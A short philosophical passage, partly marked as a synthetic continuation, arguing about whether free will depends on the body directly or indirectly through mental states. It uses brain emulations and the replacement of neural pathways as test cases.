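A defender of the indirect claim would say that the emulation only seems to have the woman's mental states. On this view, two living people can share the states that matter for free will even if one of them can't move, but a living being and a nonliving one can't share them. Thought experiments that simply stipulate the same mind in both can't refute this view, because its defender denies that such a case is possible. The defender can't use them to support the direct claim either, because they would support it only if both beings could have the same mind.

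The claim that free will depends on the body indirectly, through mental states, needs evidence that particular mental states disappear when particular parts of the body are lost. Researchers can test this one part at a time. When they replaced the path from a man's brain to his hand, he still formed intentions. This method becomes less reliable as the replacements approach a whole brain. An accurate emulation of a woman's brain would copy whatever makes her say that she feels guilty, so it would say the same whether or not it felt anything.
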